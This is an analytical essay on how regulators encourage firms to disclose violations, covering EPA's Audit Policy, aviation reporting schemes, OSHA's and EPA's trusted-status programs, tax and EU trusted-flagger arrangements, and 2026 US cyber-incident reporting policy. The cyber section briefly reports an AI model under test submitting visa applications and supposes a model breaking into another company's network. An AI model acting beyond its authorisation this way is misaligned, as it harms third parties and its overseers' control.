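Accurate reports can mislead. From the 1990s the US Department of Energy ran a voluntary register of cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, where firms could report on individual projects or on the whole company. Lyon and Maxwell cite a study of electric utilities from 1995 to 2003 in which the utilities that took part reported reductions while their emissions rose. Utilities that stayed out reduced their emissions over the same period. The program allowed participants to report successful projects and leave out their total emissions.

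*Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) examines the question on a larger scale, with data on 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. An earlier draft by Marquis and Toffel explains the measure, which uses data from Trucost, a company that estimates other companies' environmental damage. The researchers took the share of relevant indicators, such as emissions of a particular pollutant, for which a company published worldwide figures, and subtracted the share of its estimated damage that those indicators covered. In the draft's example, a railroad publishes figures for 22 of 27 pollutants, or 81%, but these account for only 51% of its damage. Its score is 0.30, which means that it published figures mostly for its less harmful pollutants. A company that published figures only for its most harmful pollutants would have a negative score.

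Companies that did more environmental damage were less selective in what they disclosed. In the draft, an increase of one standard deviation in damage went with a selectivity score about 0.10 lower, or 0.44 of a standard deviation. Marquis and Toffel attribute this to scrutiny, since heavy polluters have more reason to expect activists and journalists to check what they publish. The number of environmental groups in a company's home country and the strength of civil liberties there had no clear effect on companies in general, but where either was greater, heavy polluters were especially unlikely to be selective.

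Companies with shares listed on a foreign exchange were also less selective, with an average score of −0.106 against −0.051 for the others. Both averages are negative, so the typical company was not hiding its worst figures, and the problem lies with companies far from the average.

The measure gives a score of zero both to companies that publish nothing and to those that publish everything, though Marquis and Toffel found nearly identical results when they repeated the analysis without the silent companies. A more serious problem is that Trucost used a company's revenue in each of its industries to estimate the damage it does, so the estimate reflects what a company makes, and how much of it, more than how cleanly it operates. In steel and cement, greenhouse gases cause most of the damage, so a company that publishes only its greenhouse gas figure still looks frank. Scrutiny may well explain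 part of the pattern, but the kind of business could explain some of it too.

The pattern does fit Lyon and Maxwell's prediction that pressure makes firms with a poor outlook more open. They also point to the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, after which major oil companies, on average, doubled the space given to environmental matters in their annual reports. However, a company can fill that space with good news.

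Firms publish some bad news voluntarily. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites research in which firms disclosed negative as well as positive environmental information. Smith cites a study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma in which companies forecast bad results more often than the standard models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for frankness or fear lawsuits from investors who hear bad news late. The models are better at showing where a firm would gain by withholding information than at predicting how many firms will withhold it.

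### Checking a disclosure rule before adopting it

Before adopting a disclosure rule, a regulator can ask three questions about it.

- Can the regulator interpret silence? A firm that publishes nothing may have a bad result, a legitimate secret or no result at all. The rule should make the firm say which. It can require a list of the tests the firm ran, with the number of runs, and a reason for each result the firm withholds.
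- Can anyone detect an omission? An outsider needs to know what a complete report would contain, so the regulator should fix the list of required items before firms know their results. It also needs a total to compare with the parts. The greenhouse gas register did not require a total, and a reader who saw only the successful projects could not have known that a utility's emissions were rising.
- Does a frank firm fare worse than a quiet one? The regulator can imagine two firms with the same bad result, only one of which publishes it, and add up the penalties, lawsuits, inspections and relief that each can expect. If the frank firm comes out behind, the regulator should increase the relief for publishing or inspect quiet firms more often.

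## Forgiving violations that firms report themselves

Since 1995, the Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy has reduced penalties for firms that find, report and fix their own violations. Thousands of firms have reported violations under the policy, so researchers can study who reports, what they report and how they behave afterward. Aviation has two older schemes, and their histories suggest that much depends on who receives the report. In December 2026, the White House told federal agencies to encourage reports of cyber incidents in a similar way.

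### The terms of the Audit Policy

A civil penalty under US environmental law generally has two parts. One reflects the severity, or "gravity", of the violation, and the other recovers what the firm gained by not complying. EPA waives all of the gravity part if a firm meets nine conditions, and 75% of it if the firm meets all of them except systematic discovery. It may still collect the firm's gain. Suppose a plant saved $100,000 by delaying a required repair, and the gravity part of the penalty is $400,000. The plant pays $500,000 if inspectors find the violation. If an employee notices the violation by chance and the plant reports it, the plant pays $200,000. If the plant finds the violation in a planned audit and reports it, the plant pays $100,000. The $100,000 difference between the last two penalties gives the plant a further reason to run audits.

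| Condition | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Systematic discovery | The firm found the violation through an audit or a compliance management system |
| Voluntary discovery | The firm did not find it through monitoring, sampling or auditing that the law already requires |
| Prompt disclosure | The firm reported it in writing within 21 days of discovery, or sooner if a law demands it |
| Independence | The firm reported it before a regulator would probably have found it or heard of it from someone else |
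| Correction | The firm repaired the violation and any damage, in most cases within 60 days of discovery |
| Prevention | The firm took steps to stop it from happening again |
| No repeats | The facility had no closely related violation in the past three years, and the owner's facilities show no pattern of them over five years |
| No excluded violations | The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no possible imminent and substantial danger, and broke no order or consent agreement |
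| Cooperation | The firm cooperates with EPA |

The 21 days begin once anyone who works for the facility, from a director to an outside agent, has objective grounds to suspect a violation. A firm therefore cannot gain time by keeping a technician's suspicions from its lawyers. But because the period runs from discovery, it does not begin if nobody looks for violations.

EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of a firm that meets the conditions, even if the firm found the violation by chance. Since 1986, EPA has refrained from routinely asking firms for their audit reports, which reduces the risk that a firm's own audit will lead to an investigation.

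Firms now report most civil violations through an online system, which sends one of three automatic replies. According to EPA (2021), some routine violations receive an electronic notice that settles the matter. For others, the firm gets a letter acknowledging the report, and EPA decides whether the firm qualifies only if it later considers enforcement. The third reply is a notice that the firm is ineligible. Firms with routine violations therefore get a quick answer, while a firm with an unusual one may wait years to learn whether it qualifies for relief. Firms with unusual violations probably need the quick answer more, since doubt about relief deters reports most when the possible penalty is large.

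EPA has rarely refused relief on the ground that a violation was too dangerous. According to an agency statement quoted in EHS Daily Advisor, it did so fewer than a dozen times among the nearly 28,000 facilities that reported between 1995 and 2020. One of those cases involved an employee's death and another a release that forced an evacuation. The low number of refusals should reassure firms that are unsure whether the exclusion covers their violation. However, it reflects only firms that reported, and those with the most dangerous violations may never have done so.

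EPA offers more generous terms to companies that have just bought a facility. A new owner that reports violations, or signs an audit agreement, within nine months of the purchase can get relief for more kinds of violation. EPA may also waive penalties for the money saved by delaying required spending, as *Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025) explains. This makes sense because the new owner did not commit the earlier violations, so forgiving them does little to weaken its incentive to prevent new ones. But the prospect of forgiveness could perhaps help a seller get a better price for a neglected plant.

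### What firms report

Between 1997 and 2003, nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy. By 2020, nearly 28,000 facilities had done so since 1995, belonging to more than 10,000 companies and other organizations. According to EPA, more than half of the violations were failures to report under the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which requires facilities to tell officials and the public about hazardous chemicals.

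*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* (Stretesky, 2006) compared 551 companies that used the Audit Policy with 551 that had not used it and were caught by the authorities. Companies that came forward were more likely to report paperwork violations than illegal emissions. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reached a similar conclusion by comparing self-reported violations with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement.

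Some firms probably report small violations and hide large ones, but the policy's terms would produce much of the tilt toward paperwork violations even if no firm did this. Many large plants have to monitor their emissions by law, and a violation that this monitoring reveals doesn't count as a voluntary discovery. Firms can also correct a missing form well within 60 days, while a new pollution control may take much longer to install. So EPA can't use the share of paperwork violations to estimate how many emissions violations firms are concealing. It would have to inspect a random sample of facilities and check whether firms already knew about the violations it found.

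Paperwork violations can matter too. A fire crew arriving at a warehouse is in more danger if it lacks an accurate list of the chemicals inside. But a regulator looking for hidden emissions should not take a large number of reports as evidence that it is finding them.

### Do inspections prompt reports?

Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, combined records of Audit Policy disclosures with the enforcement histories of individual facilities. They found that facilities were more likely to report a violation if they had recently been inspected or faced another enforcement measure, and where they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Immunity may have a drawback, however, since Guerrero and Innes found more pollution in states that granted sweeping immunity.

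Stretesky found no such effect. Companies that had used the policy did not differ reliably in their history of inspections and enforcement from companies that the authorities had caught. Both results could be correct because they come from different comparisons. An invented example with 2,000 firms in violation shows how.

| | Recently inspected | Not recently inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in violation | 1,000 | 1,000 |
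| Firms that report themselves | 40 | 20 |
| Firms that the authorities catch | 80 | 40 |

In this example, a recent inspection doubles the chance that a firm will report, from 2% to 4%. It also doubles the chance that the authorities will catch the firm, perhaps because inspectors tend to return to places they have visited before. Two-thirds of the firms that reported had a recent inspection, and so did two-thirds of the firms that the authorities caught. A researcher who compared only those two groups would find no difference in how many had been inspected, even though inspections had prompted half of the reports from inspected firms.

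Stretesky's design is well suited to studying how violations that firms report differ from violations that inspectors find. A comparison with facilities in general is better for estimating the effect of inspections on reporting, but it has a selection problem of its own. Agencies send inspectors where they expect violations, and those places have more to report. Researchers can adjust for a facility's size and past record, but not for everything an inspector knows. Short and Toffel's result is therefore good evidence that inspections and reports are correlated, and somewhat weaker evidence of how many reports an additional inspection would produce.

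### Do firms that report improve?

A regulator that excuses a firm from inspection because it reported its own violations assumes that the firm will now police itself. Toffel and Short tested this assumption in the final version of *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) by comparing facilities that had reported violations with similar ones that had not. They found that regulators shifted inspections away from the facilities that reported, and that those facilities then improved in regulatory compliance and environmental performance. They concluded that the lighter scrutiny was justified.

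Their 2008 version had found this pattern only among facilities with clean records. Both findings could hold if most facilities that report have clean records, because a real effect among them could produce an average improvement for the whole group. It is also plausible that the effect depends on a facility's record. When a facility with few past violations reports one, this suggests that its internal checks work. A facility with many may report one because it wants to look better, or because it has so many that it could hardly avoid finding some. But the two versions are not independent studies, so a difference between them is a weak basis for a strict rule.

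How much of the improvement the reports explain is also uncertain. Suppose inspectors make 300 visits to a group of facilities and find a violation on 20% of them, or 60 violations. After the facilities report, inspectors make only 200 visits and find violations at the same rate. Recorded violations fall by a third, to 40, although nothing at the facilities has changed. Counting violations per visit corrects for the drop in visits, but not for inspectors also becoming more lenient. The improvement in environmental performance is harder to attribute to lenient inspectors, although much US data on toxic releases comes from the firms themselves.

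A plant may also report after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better anyway. Or a new manager may arrive, order an audit, report the violations it reveals and replace the faulty equipment. In both cases the plant that reports is improving, but the regulator's offer did not cause the improvement. This distinction matters a great deal to an agency that hopes to make bad firms better by inviting them to report, and less to one that only wants to know where to send its inspectors.

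EPA's published offer also did not include fewer inspections. It covers penalties, prosecution and requests for audit reports. Once firms know that reporting a violation will keep inspectors away, their reports will become a poorer guide to how well they police themselves, as Goodhart's law predicts. The pressure on firms to be frank may also fade, because inspections seem to prompt reports, and reports then reduce inspections. An agency could guard against this by making any reduction in inspections temporary and by continuing to inspect a random sample of the firms that report.

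### Self-reporting when enforcement weakens

The Audit Policy is still in force, but the enforcement around it has changed. In an internal memo of December 5, 2025, Craig Pritzlaff, the acting head of EPA's enforcement office, made compliance the primary goal instead of aggressive enforcement or prolonged negotiation (Fish and Walkley 2026, *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*). EPA calls this approach "compliance first" and also promotes self-reporting and audits under it (Mondaq, *Compliance First*). By September 2026, Aldhous (2026), in *The Trump EPA Is a Toothless Friend of Polluting Industries*, was describing a broad retreat by EPA from protecting clean air and water.

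If firms report mostly because they fear being caught, weaker enforcement should produce fewer reports. But some lawyers have advised clients to come forward now. Butler Snow's *EPA's Compliance First Orientation Offers Opportunity for Regulated Entities* urges companies in Tennessee to use the policy while EPA keeps its present stance. That advice can make sense even when inspections are rare, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. Reporting now settles the matter on lenient terms before a stricter administration could pursue it.

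Some lawyers see little new in the offer. K&L Gates' *Navigating EPA's New Enforcement Playbook* (2026) criticizes the memo as vague and notes that it neither creates a privilege for audit reports nor changes penalty policies. The number of violations that firms report over the next few years should help show whether they respond more to the risk of detection or to the regulator's generosity. The types of violations will matter more than the total, because a rise in reports of late paperwork would be weak evidence for either explanation.

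### Two aviation schemes

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US civil aviation, invited pilots and others to report hazards in 1975. Many were reluctant to report to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its analysts read each report, remove details that could identify people, and return a receipt to the person who sent it. They then warn the FAA and the industry about hazards and keep a database that researchers can search.

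If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it still records it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if the pilot can use the receipt to show that they reported to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent, and the pilot must have had no other recorded violation in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes are not covered. Because filing a report barely raises the pilot's chance of punishment and can protect against it, a pilot has good reason to file one even when detection is unlikely.

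This arrangement produces many frank reports but limits what the FAA can do with them. The agency can learn that pilots keep misreading a sign at a certain airport and have the sign changed, but it cannot require a particular pilot to retrain because it does not know who filed the report. No one can use the number of reports to estimate how often a hazard occurs, either, because nobody knows what share of pilots report it.

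Under a separate program, begun in 1990, airlines report their own violations directly to the FAA. The agency waives the fine if the airline reports the violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it at once and develops a lasting fix. Unlike NASA, the FAA knows which airline reported and can make sure it carries out the fix, though in practice an FAA inspector has to insist on it.

On March 15, 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. The disclosure program required the airline to stop the violation immediately, but the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest accepted the disclosure and let the airline keep the aircraft in service. They made another 1,451 flights by March 23, and Southwest later found cracks in six of the planes.

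The case became public in 2008, when two other FAA inspectors testified before Congress about how they had tried to raise the alarm. The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA office had become too close to Southwest. The office had repeatedly accepted the airline's disclosures of missed safety work without making sure it had a comprehensive solution. The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

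Southwest's report was open and truthful, but it protected the airline from a penalty while the danger to the public continued for eight days. The inspector general recommended that a second official review each disclosure before the FAA accepts it and closes the case. This adds little work and prevents one friendly inspector from forgiving a violation alone. The two inspectors who came forward also provided a check that neither the airline nor their own office controlled.

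### Relief for reports of cyber incidents

In October 2026 the leaders of the US government's AI task force, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Force, warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or inadequate correction. The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic model under test that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). One of the leaders, Emil Michael, was to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of hacks and other failures. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so the warning had little legal force.

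On November 12 the task force discussed a gentler approach for a different group, considering how to encourage operators in banking, energy and emergency services to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). On December 7 the White House issued a memo on voluntary reports. Its central instruction is that agencies "immediately review their existing policies and authorities" on cybersecurity incidents and reporting, and take lawful measures to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing" (Geller, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*, 2026).

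Those words direct agencies to act but do not protect anyone on their own. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) describes the 12 months as a period for encouraging reports and proposing ways to ease liability. A Korean account, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026), treats the period as a deadline for the agencies to prepare their measures. On either reading, a company that reported an incident the next day could not count on any new protection until the relevant agency adopted it.

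According to 정, the memo is meant to cover both individuals and companies that find a vulnerability or an incident and voluntarily report it so that someone can repair or prevent harm. It includes incidents that the law does not require anyone to disclose. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, addressed the offer to operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", so an AI developer could perhaps benefit if it reported that its model had broken into another company's network. A false tip to the police would probably not qualify, since it is not a cybersecurity incident. The relief in December is therefore not mainly for the companies that received the warning in October.

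Stan notes that under the guidance, firms remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report and strengthening their defenses. The agencies' own measures will set the important details, including how long a firm has to make the repair and who confirms it.

The White House also meant the memo as a stopgap in case the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expires, according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector* (2026). That law lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server used in an attack, with one another and with the government. It protects them from lawsuits over the sharing and, with some limits, from antitrust claims. It does not protect a company from customers who sue because its poor security exposed their data.

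The law lapsed for a time in 2025, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension, approved on September 2, 2026, runs to December 11, four days after the date of the memo. In November a coalition of 35 industry groups asked Congress for a longer renewal (DiMolfetta 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). Associations of infrastructure operators wanted another ten years (Geller 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). If the law expires, its protections will still cover information that companies shared while it was in force, but not anything they share later.

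In a memo, the president can tell federal agencies how to use their discretion, but only legislation can take away a customer's right to sue. The memo may therefore help most with federal agencies' penalties, while companies may be more worried about private lawsuits.

### How the offer compares with earlier ones

When lawsuits account for most of what a company would lose by reporting a violation, and the violation is unlikely to be discovered otherwise, even waiving the entire fine will not persuade the company to report it. To encourage reporting in these cases, agencies would also have to keep reports confidential enough to limit the lawsuits.

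Short and Toffel's findings suggest that agencies should not expect much from relief alone. EPA received reports from firms that inspectors had visited recently. If nobody is obliged to disclose a cyber incident, there may be no inspector and no violation, so an agency has little to forgive. Mandatory reporting could change this. A 2022 law will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, but the detailed rules were still pending in September 2026, according to *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026). Once those rules take effect, voluntary relief will matter mostly for near misses and smaller incidents.

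Unlike a polluter, a company that suffers a cyberattack is often a victim, and reporting the attack may bring it government help or a warning about the attacker's next move. These benefits could persuade companies to report even when fear of inspection would not. An AI developer whose own model caused the incident has less incentive to report, because it can expect more blame and less help.

Agencies should also expect companies to report the easiest information first. Under the Audit Policy, companies often reported missing paperwork. After cyber incidents, they would probably report lists of suspicious addresses, which they can share without revealing how an attacker got in. An agency that wants more useful information should ask for specific details, such as when the intrusion began, how the company discovered it and which safeguard failed.

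A neutral recipient like NASA could make companies more willing to share information. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are many thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies build frontier AI models, so a detailed account of a failed safety test could identify its author even without a name. A binding limit on how agencies may use a report would protect AI developers more reliably than anonymity.

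The Southwest case suggests that, whoever receives the reports, a company should get relief only after it has stopped the danger and an official who does not work with it every day has confirmed the repair. The Audit Policy's 60-day deadline would be far too long to leave a route into a hospital's network open, so an agency would need to require immediate containment and allow more time for a lasting repair.

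Agencies could also plan now to test whether the offer works. Criminal groups that steal data for extortion often publish the names of victims that refuse to pay. An agency could check what share of the US companies on those lists had reported the attack before their names appeared, and whether that share rises after the agency introduces its relief. The lists would omit victims that pay quietly, but the companies on them could not choose which incidents the agency counts.

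## Granting and withdrawing trusted status

Trusted status, unlike relief for a single violation, gives a firm lighter or faster treatment until someone withdraws the status. The regulator screens applicants and expects those it accepts to keep behaving as they did when they applied. Two US programs that offered members fewer routine inspections show how that expectation can fail. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run its Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) since 1982. EPA modeled its National Environmental Performance Track on VPP and ran it from 2000 to 2009.

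### Application and screening

OSHA sends a team to each worksite before admitting it, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013). *Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) reports that EPA relied on paperwork. The table compares EPA's entry tests with those for "Star", the highest level of VPP.

| | VPP | Performance Track |
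|---|---|---|
| Management system | Leadership and employee involvement, analysis of the worksite, control of hazards, and training, for contractors as well as employees | An environmental management system, which from 2004 an independent auditor had to check |
| Past record | Injury and illness rates below the industry average | No environmental conviction in five years and no significant civil violation in three |
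| Promises | Correction within 90 days of any hazard the team finds | Four measurable goals beyond what the law requires (two for small facilities) |
| Visit before admission | Yes | No |
| Applicants admitted | 83% to 99% in the four regions with the best records | 75% over the life of the program |

OSHA's team walks through the site, interviews workers, reads medical records and recalculates the injury rates. The team can include safety professionals from sites already in the program, which saves OSHA staff time but lets current members help judge applicants.

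EPA admitted facilities based on a 29-page form and a search of enforcement records. Reviewers rarely found fault with an applicant's management system on paper. But when EPA visited 24 members in 2003, it found substandard systems at 15 of them. These problems declined after EPA began to require an independent audit, which suggests that much of the problem was weak screening.

High admission rates don't prove that screening was lax, because weak candidates may not have applied. EPA also helped applicants correct their forms, often over several rounds, which made the forms weaker evidence of how the plants ran.

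A larger problem was that EPA called its members "top performers" without comparing them with anyone else. It had data on achievements and goals only from applicants, who chose their own goals. OSHA did compare injury rates with industry averages. But it describes its members as exemplary, and a site can be safer than average without being exemplary.

### What the status is worth

The VPP exemption covers only programmed inspections, the kind OSHA schedules without a complaint or an accident. OSHA still inspects after a death, a catastrophe, a complaint or a referral. Performance Track made its members a low priority for routine inspections, allowed some to store hazardous waste two or three times as long as normal, and let them file some air pollution reports less often. Members could also fly a Performance Track flag and use the program's logo.

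The regulatory benefits were worth little to most members. In 2004 EPA estimated that reduced monitoring and greater flexibility would save all members together about $700,000 over three years, which Coglianese and Nash calculate as roughly $1,350 per facility per year. In a 2006 survey, regulatory incentives ranked last among twelve possible reasons for joining. EPA also depended on the states to deliver much of the relief, and by September 2006 only fifteen had agreed to make members a low priority for inspection, some with restrictions. EPA's own evaluations gave states a reason not to agree, because they judged state agencies partly by how many inspections they carried out, and a state that inspected members less would look less active.

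A more valuable status does not necessarily attract more members. Coglianese and Nash found that EPA's more generous programs had stricter entry requirements and fewer members. Performance Track had 547 members when it closed, a tiny fraction of the facilities EPA regulates. Opening a site to a regulator can also seem risky. When OSHA launched the voluntary Safety Champions Program in March 2026, Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Debuts Safety Champions Program for Employers* (2026) relayed experts' advice to weigh participation against the enforcement risks.

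If trusted status brings only modest privileges, granting it to the wrong firm does limited harm. But firms also have little to lose, so the threat of withdrawal will not do much to keep them careful.

### Whether members performed better

In 2007 EPA's inspector general roughly compared randomly chosen members with their industry averages. Of 27 members with data on toxic releases, 22 released less than average. Of 35 with compliance data, 22 had better records than average. EPA took this as proof that its members led their peers. Coglianese and Nash object that better than average is not the same as best, and that more than a third of the members in the compliance comparison were worse than average.

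They also report two comparisons of their own. Among early applicants, the facilities that EPA admitted released fewer toxic chemicals than those that it rejected or that withdrew. The difference was about three million pounds in two of three statistical models, but it was no longer statistically significant when the measure accounted for how dangerous the chemicals were and how many people they could reach. The second comparison ranked 129 members by risk against all facilities that report toxic releases. Of these members, 83 (64%) fell in the riskier half of the ranking, compared with the roughly 50% expected if members were typical. This shows that EPA had little support for calling members leaders. It is only weak evidence that they were worse managed, because the ranking does not adjust for industry or size, and a large plant near a city will rank badly however well it is run.

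Members did show more interest than non-members in dealing with outsiders. Coglianese and Nash compared members with similar facilities that had not joined and surveyed 3,947 facilities in four industries. Members placed more value on government recognition and on contact with their communities. Such "extroverted" plants may give a regulator useful information, but they are not necessarily cleaner than plants whose managers avoid publicity.

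EPA's evidence that the program itself improved performance was weaker still. The agency credited members with saving 2.87 billion gallons of water, among other gains, but had no figures for what similar non-members saved over the same period. Members often chose goals that would cut their own costs, such as using less water or energy. The inspector general found that only 2 of 30 members met all their goals within three years. EPA replied that many of the goals were deliberately ambitious and that members had met more than half of them. These findings are compatible, but they don't show what members would have done without the program.

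OSHA has had similar trouble assessing its voluntary programs. Toffel and Short quote a 2004 finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that OSHA lacked the data to assess them fully. OSHA then commissioned a study from the Gallup Organization, but GAO judged it neither reliable nor valid.

Yet OSHA could have used its backlog of applications to test whether the program reduced injuries. In one region, applications waited an average of 687 days before OSHA began to process them. If OSHA had taken qualified applicants in random order, it could have compared injuries at the sites it admitted early with injuries at the sites still waiting. Any systematic difference would have come from the program, because the two groups would have been equally keen to join. To guard against underreporting, OSHA could have used an independent measure of injuries, such as workers'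 compensation claims.

### Monitoring and renewal

VPP sites send OSHA a self-evaluation every year. OSHA revisits a Star site 30 to 42 months after approval and every 60 months after that. Performance Track members also reported each year and had to reapply with new goals every three years. EPA made about 250 site visits over the life of the program, to fewer than a third of the 783 facilities it admitted.

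Department of Labor auditors found that OSHA's national records for 2012 showed 200 of 1,834 sites overdue for a visit, by an average of 449 days. Even after OSHA supplied information missing from those records, at least 127 sites had been overdue by six months or more. The agency kept its data in at least eleven unreconciled databases, whose participant totals ranged from 1,743 to 1,859. In 38 of 63 evaluations that the auditors checked, the injury rates differed by more than half from those based on the employers' annual reports. The auditors did not choose the 63 at random, and some of the differences may be clerical, but OSHA still needs to know which rates are correct because it bases an exemption on them.

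Even with perfect data, a site could have kept its exemption for years after its injury rates rose above the industry average. OSHA's policy compared three-year averages, with up to four years of data for small sites. A site that exceeded the benchmark had two years to bring its rates down, so it could stay in the program for up to six years after they rose. In 2012, 108 sites had three-year rates above the average. OSHA put 75 of them on two-year plans, and 5 withdrew. For the other 28, OSHA either had no record of any action or acknowledged that it had failed to impose the required plan.

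OSHA defended the wait by arguing that yearly rates fluctuate and that injuries are only one sign of how safe a site is. The first point has some merit. Suppose a site with the average injury rate for its industry would have four injuries a year. A site twice as safe would still have five or more in about 5% of years by chance. Over three years, its chance of exceeding the average falls below 1%. However, a site twice as dangerous as the average would have five or more injuries in about 90% of single years. Waiting three years therefore protects a few good sites but also leaves many bad ones alone.

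OSHA could avoid this choice by responding more severely as evidence accumulates. One bad year could lead to a visit, which does a safe site little harm, and three bad years could lead to removal. OSHA's manual already let regional offices ask for an explanation when rates changed sharply, but it didn't require them to do anything until the three-year average was too high.

The regulator must also decide what happens if it misses a renewal date. Under VPP the site keeps its status, so delay benefits sites that would fail the review. Ending the status on that date would be unfair to a good site, because the delay may not be its fault. Budget cuts, for example, limited OSHA's travel for half of the 2013 fiscal year. As a compromise, an overdue site could keep its title but return to the ordinary list for programmed inspections. A well-run site would have little to fear from an inspection, and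 every site would have a reason to press for its renewal visit.

### After a death or a serious violation

Between October 2008 and September 2012, OSHA cited 79 VPP sites for serious violations after inspections that followed deaths, catastrophic injuries, complaints or referrals. By April 2013, 55 of them remained in the program with no change in status. Another 22 had left or were about to, and OSHA had placed 2 on conditional status. OSHA visited only about a third of the 79 to follow up. In other cases officials read the file, telephoned the site or spoke to the inspectors' office.

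Keeping a site in the program after a serious violation can be the right decision, because the violation does not prove that the site's whole safety system has failed, and some of these cases began with a complaint rather than an injury. But OSHA's policy did not require anyone to find out why the system had failed to protect workers, or whether OSHA should have found the weakness when it evaluated the site. Without that inquiry, the agency had little basis for deciding that a site still deserved its exemption.

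The auditors counted the 79 sites and another 157 with high injury rates, and concluded that 13% of participants did not fully protect their workers. OSHA disputed that interpretation of injury rates and said the vast majority of sites were exemplary.

GAO had already found in 2009 that some sites stayed in VPP after they stopped meeting its standards, as Coglianese and Nash note. That August OSHA's acting head ordered regional offices to tighten their administration of the program (Barab 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). The auditors acknowledged in 2013 that OSHA had taken some steps but still found the controls insufficient.

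OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs (VPP) are still running. In 2026 OSHA aligned them with its general recommendations for safety programs, and the association of VPP participants endorsed the change, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026).

EPA halted Performance Track in March 2009 after several years of criticism. In 2006 an environmental group identified fourteen members that appeared to have broken federal environmental law at least six times in three years. The inspector general's report followed in 2007, and in December 2008 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* published a critical investigation. It quoted Lisa Jackson, who was about to be nominated to lead EPA, as calling Performance Track one of "those window-dressing programs that has little value". Jackson halted it two months after taking office, officially because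 it came from a different era and might not suit current challenges. Some EPA staff also thought it took too much time away from regulation for too few plants.

In a RAND Corporation report, *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, Rudavsky (2010) judged the program a mixed success and urged EPA to keep looking for new approaches. Coglianese and Nash add that the report faulted EPA for never creating a second, higher tier of membership. With a single tier, EPA gave its best and worst members the same benefits, and they all lost those benefits on the same day when EPA closed the program.

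### Early certainty for taxpayers

Tax authorities offer a different privilege to companies that disclose more about their taxes. Under the Compliance Assurance Process, which the US Internal Revenue Service began in 2005, a large company discloses its significant transactions during the year and tries to agree with the agency on their tax treatment before filing its return. The agency then checks mainly that the return matches what they agreed. A company with a good record can move to a phase with less review. The Dutch tax authority introduced a similar arrangement, called horizontal monitoring, at about the same time. A company agrees to raise doubtful tax positions early and maintain good internal controls, and the authority agrees to answer promptly and rely less on audits after the fact.

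The company gains certainty. If it does not know whether a merger has left it owing an extra $20 million in tax, it may have to set the money aside for years until an audit settles the question. An early answer is therefore useful even if it is unfavorable. The tax authority gets the facts while the people who arranged the merger still remember them.

This offer will appeal most to companies that already expect to be able to defend their tax positions. A company whose savings depend on the authority overlooking something gains little from an early answer. So if audits later find less unpaid tax at members than at other companies, the reason may be who joined rather than what the program achieved. The authority could better measure its gain by comparing staff hours and disputes for the same companies before and after they join. It would also have to fully audit a few randomly chosen members,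 because agreeing on every transaction a company disclosed does not show whether it left any out.

### Priority for trusted flaggers

Trusted flaggers under Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act are outside organizations, such as hotlines for reports of child abuse images, that notify online platforms of content they believe to be illegal. They are not the companies that the law sets out to regulate, and their status gives them priority rather than an exemption. A platform must deal with their notices first and decide on them without undue delay, but it does not have to agree with them.

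An organization applies for trusted flagger status to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator, in the EU country where it is established. It must show expertise in identifying illegal content, independence from online platforms, and diligence, accuracy and objectivity in its work. Once granted, the status applies to platforms throughout the EU. At least once a year, the flagger must publish a report that breaks down its notices by company, by type of content and by what the company did in response. The report must also explain how the flagger protects its independence.

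If a platform has information that a flagger has sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported notices, it must pass that information to the coordinator. If the coordinator sees good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger until the investigation ends. The coordinator can revoke the status if the flagger no longer meets the conditions, but must first give the flagger a chance to respond. Article 22 sets no expiry date for the status, so coordinators have to rely on these checks instead of the renewals used in other schemes.

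The phrase "a significant number" could lead to unfair decisions. A flagger that sends 100,000 notices a year with a 1% error rate makes 1,000 mistakes, while a far less reliable one that sends 100 notices with a 30% error rate makes only 30. A coordinator should therefore look at the share of bad notices as well as the total. It also has to consider who is complaining. Fast handling is a burden on the platform, which gives it good reason to report careless flaggers, but it might also welcome the suspension of a diligent one.

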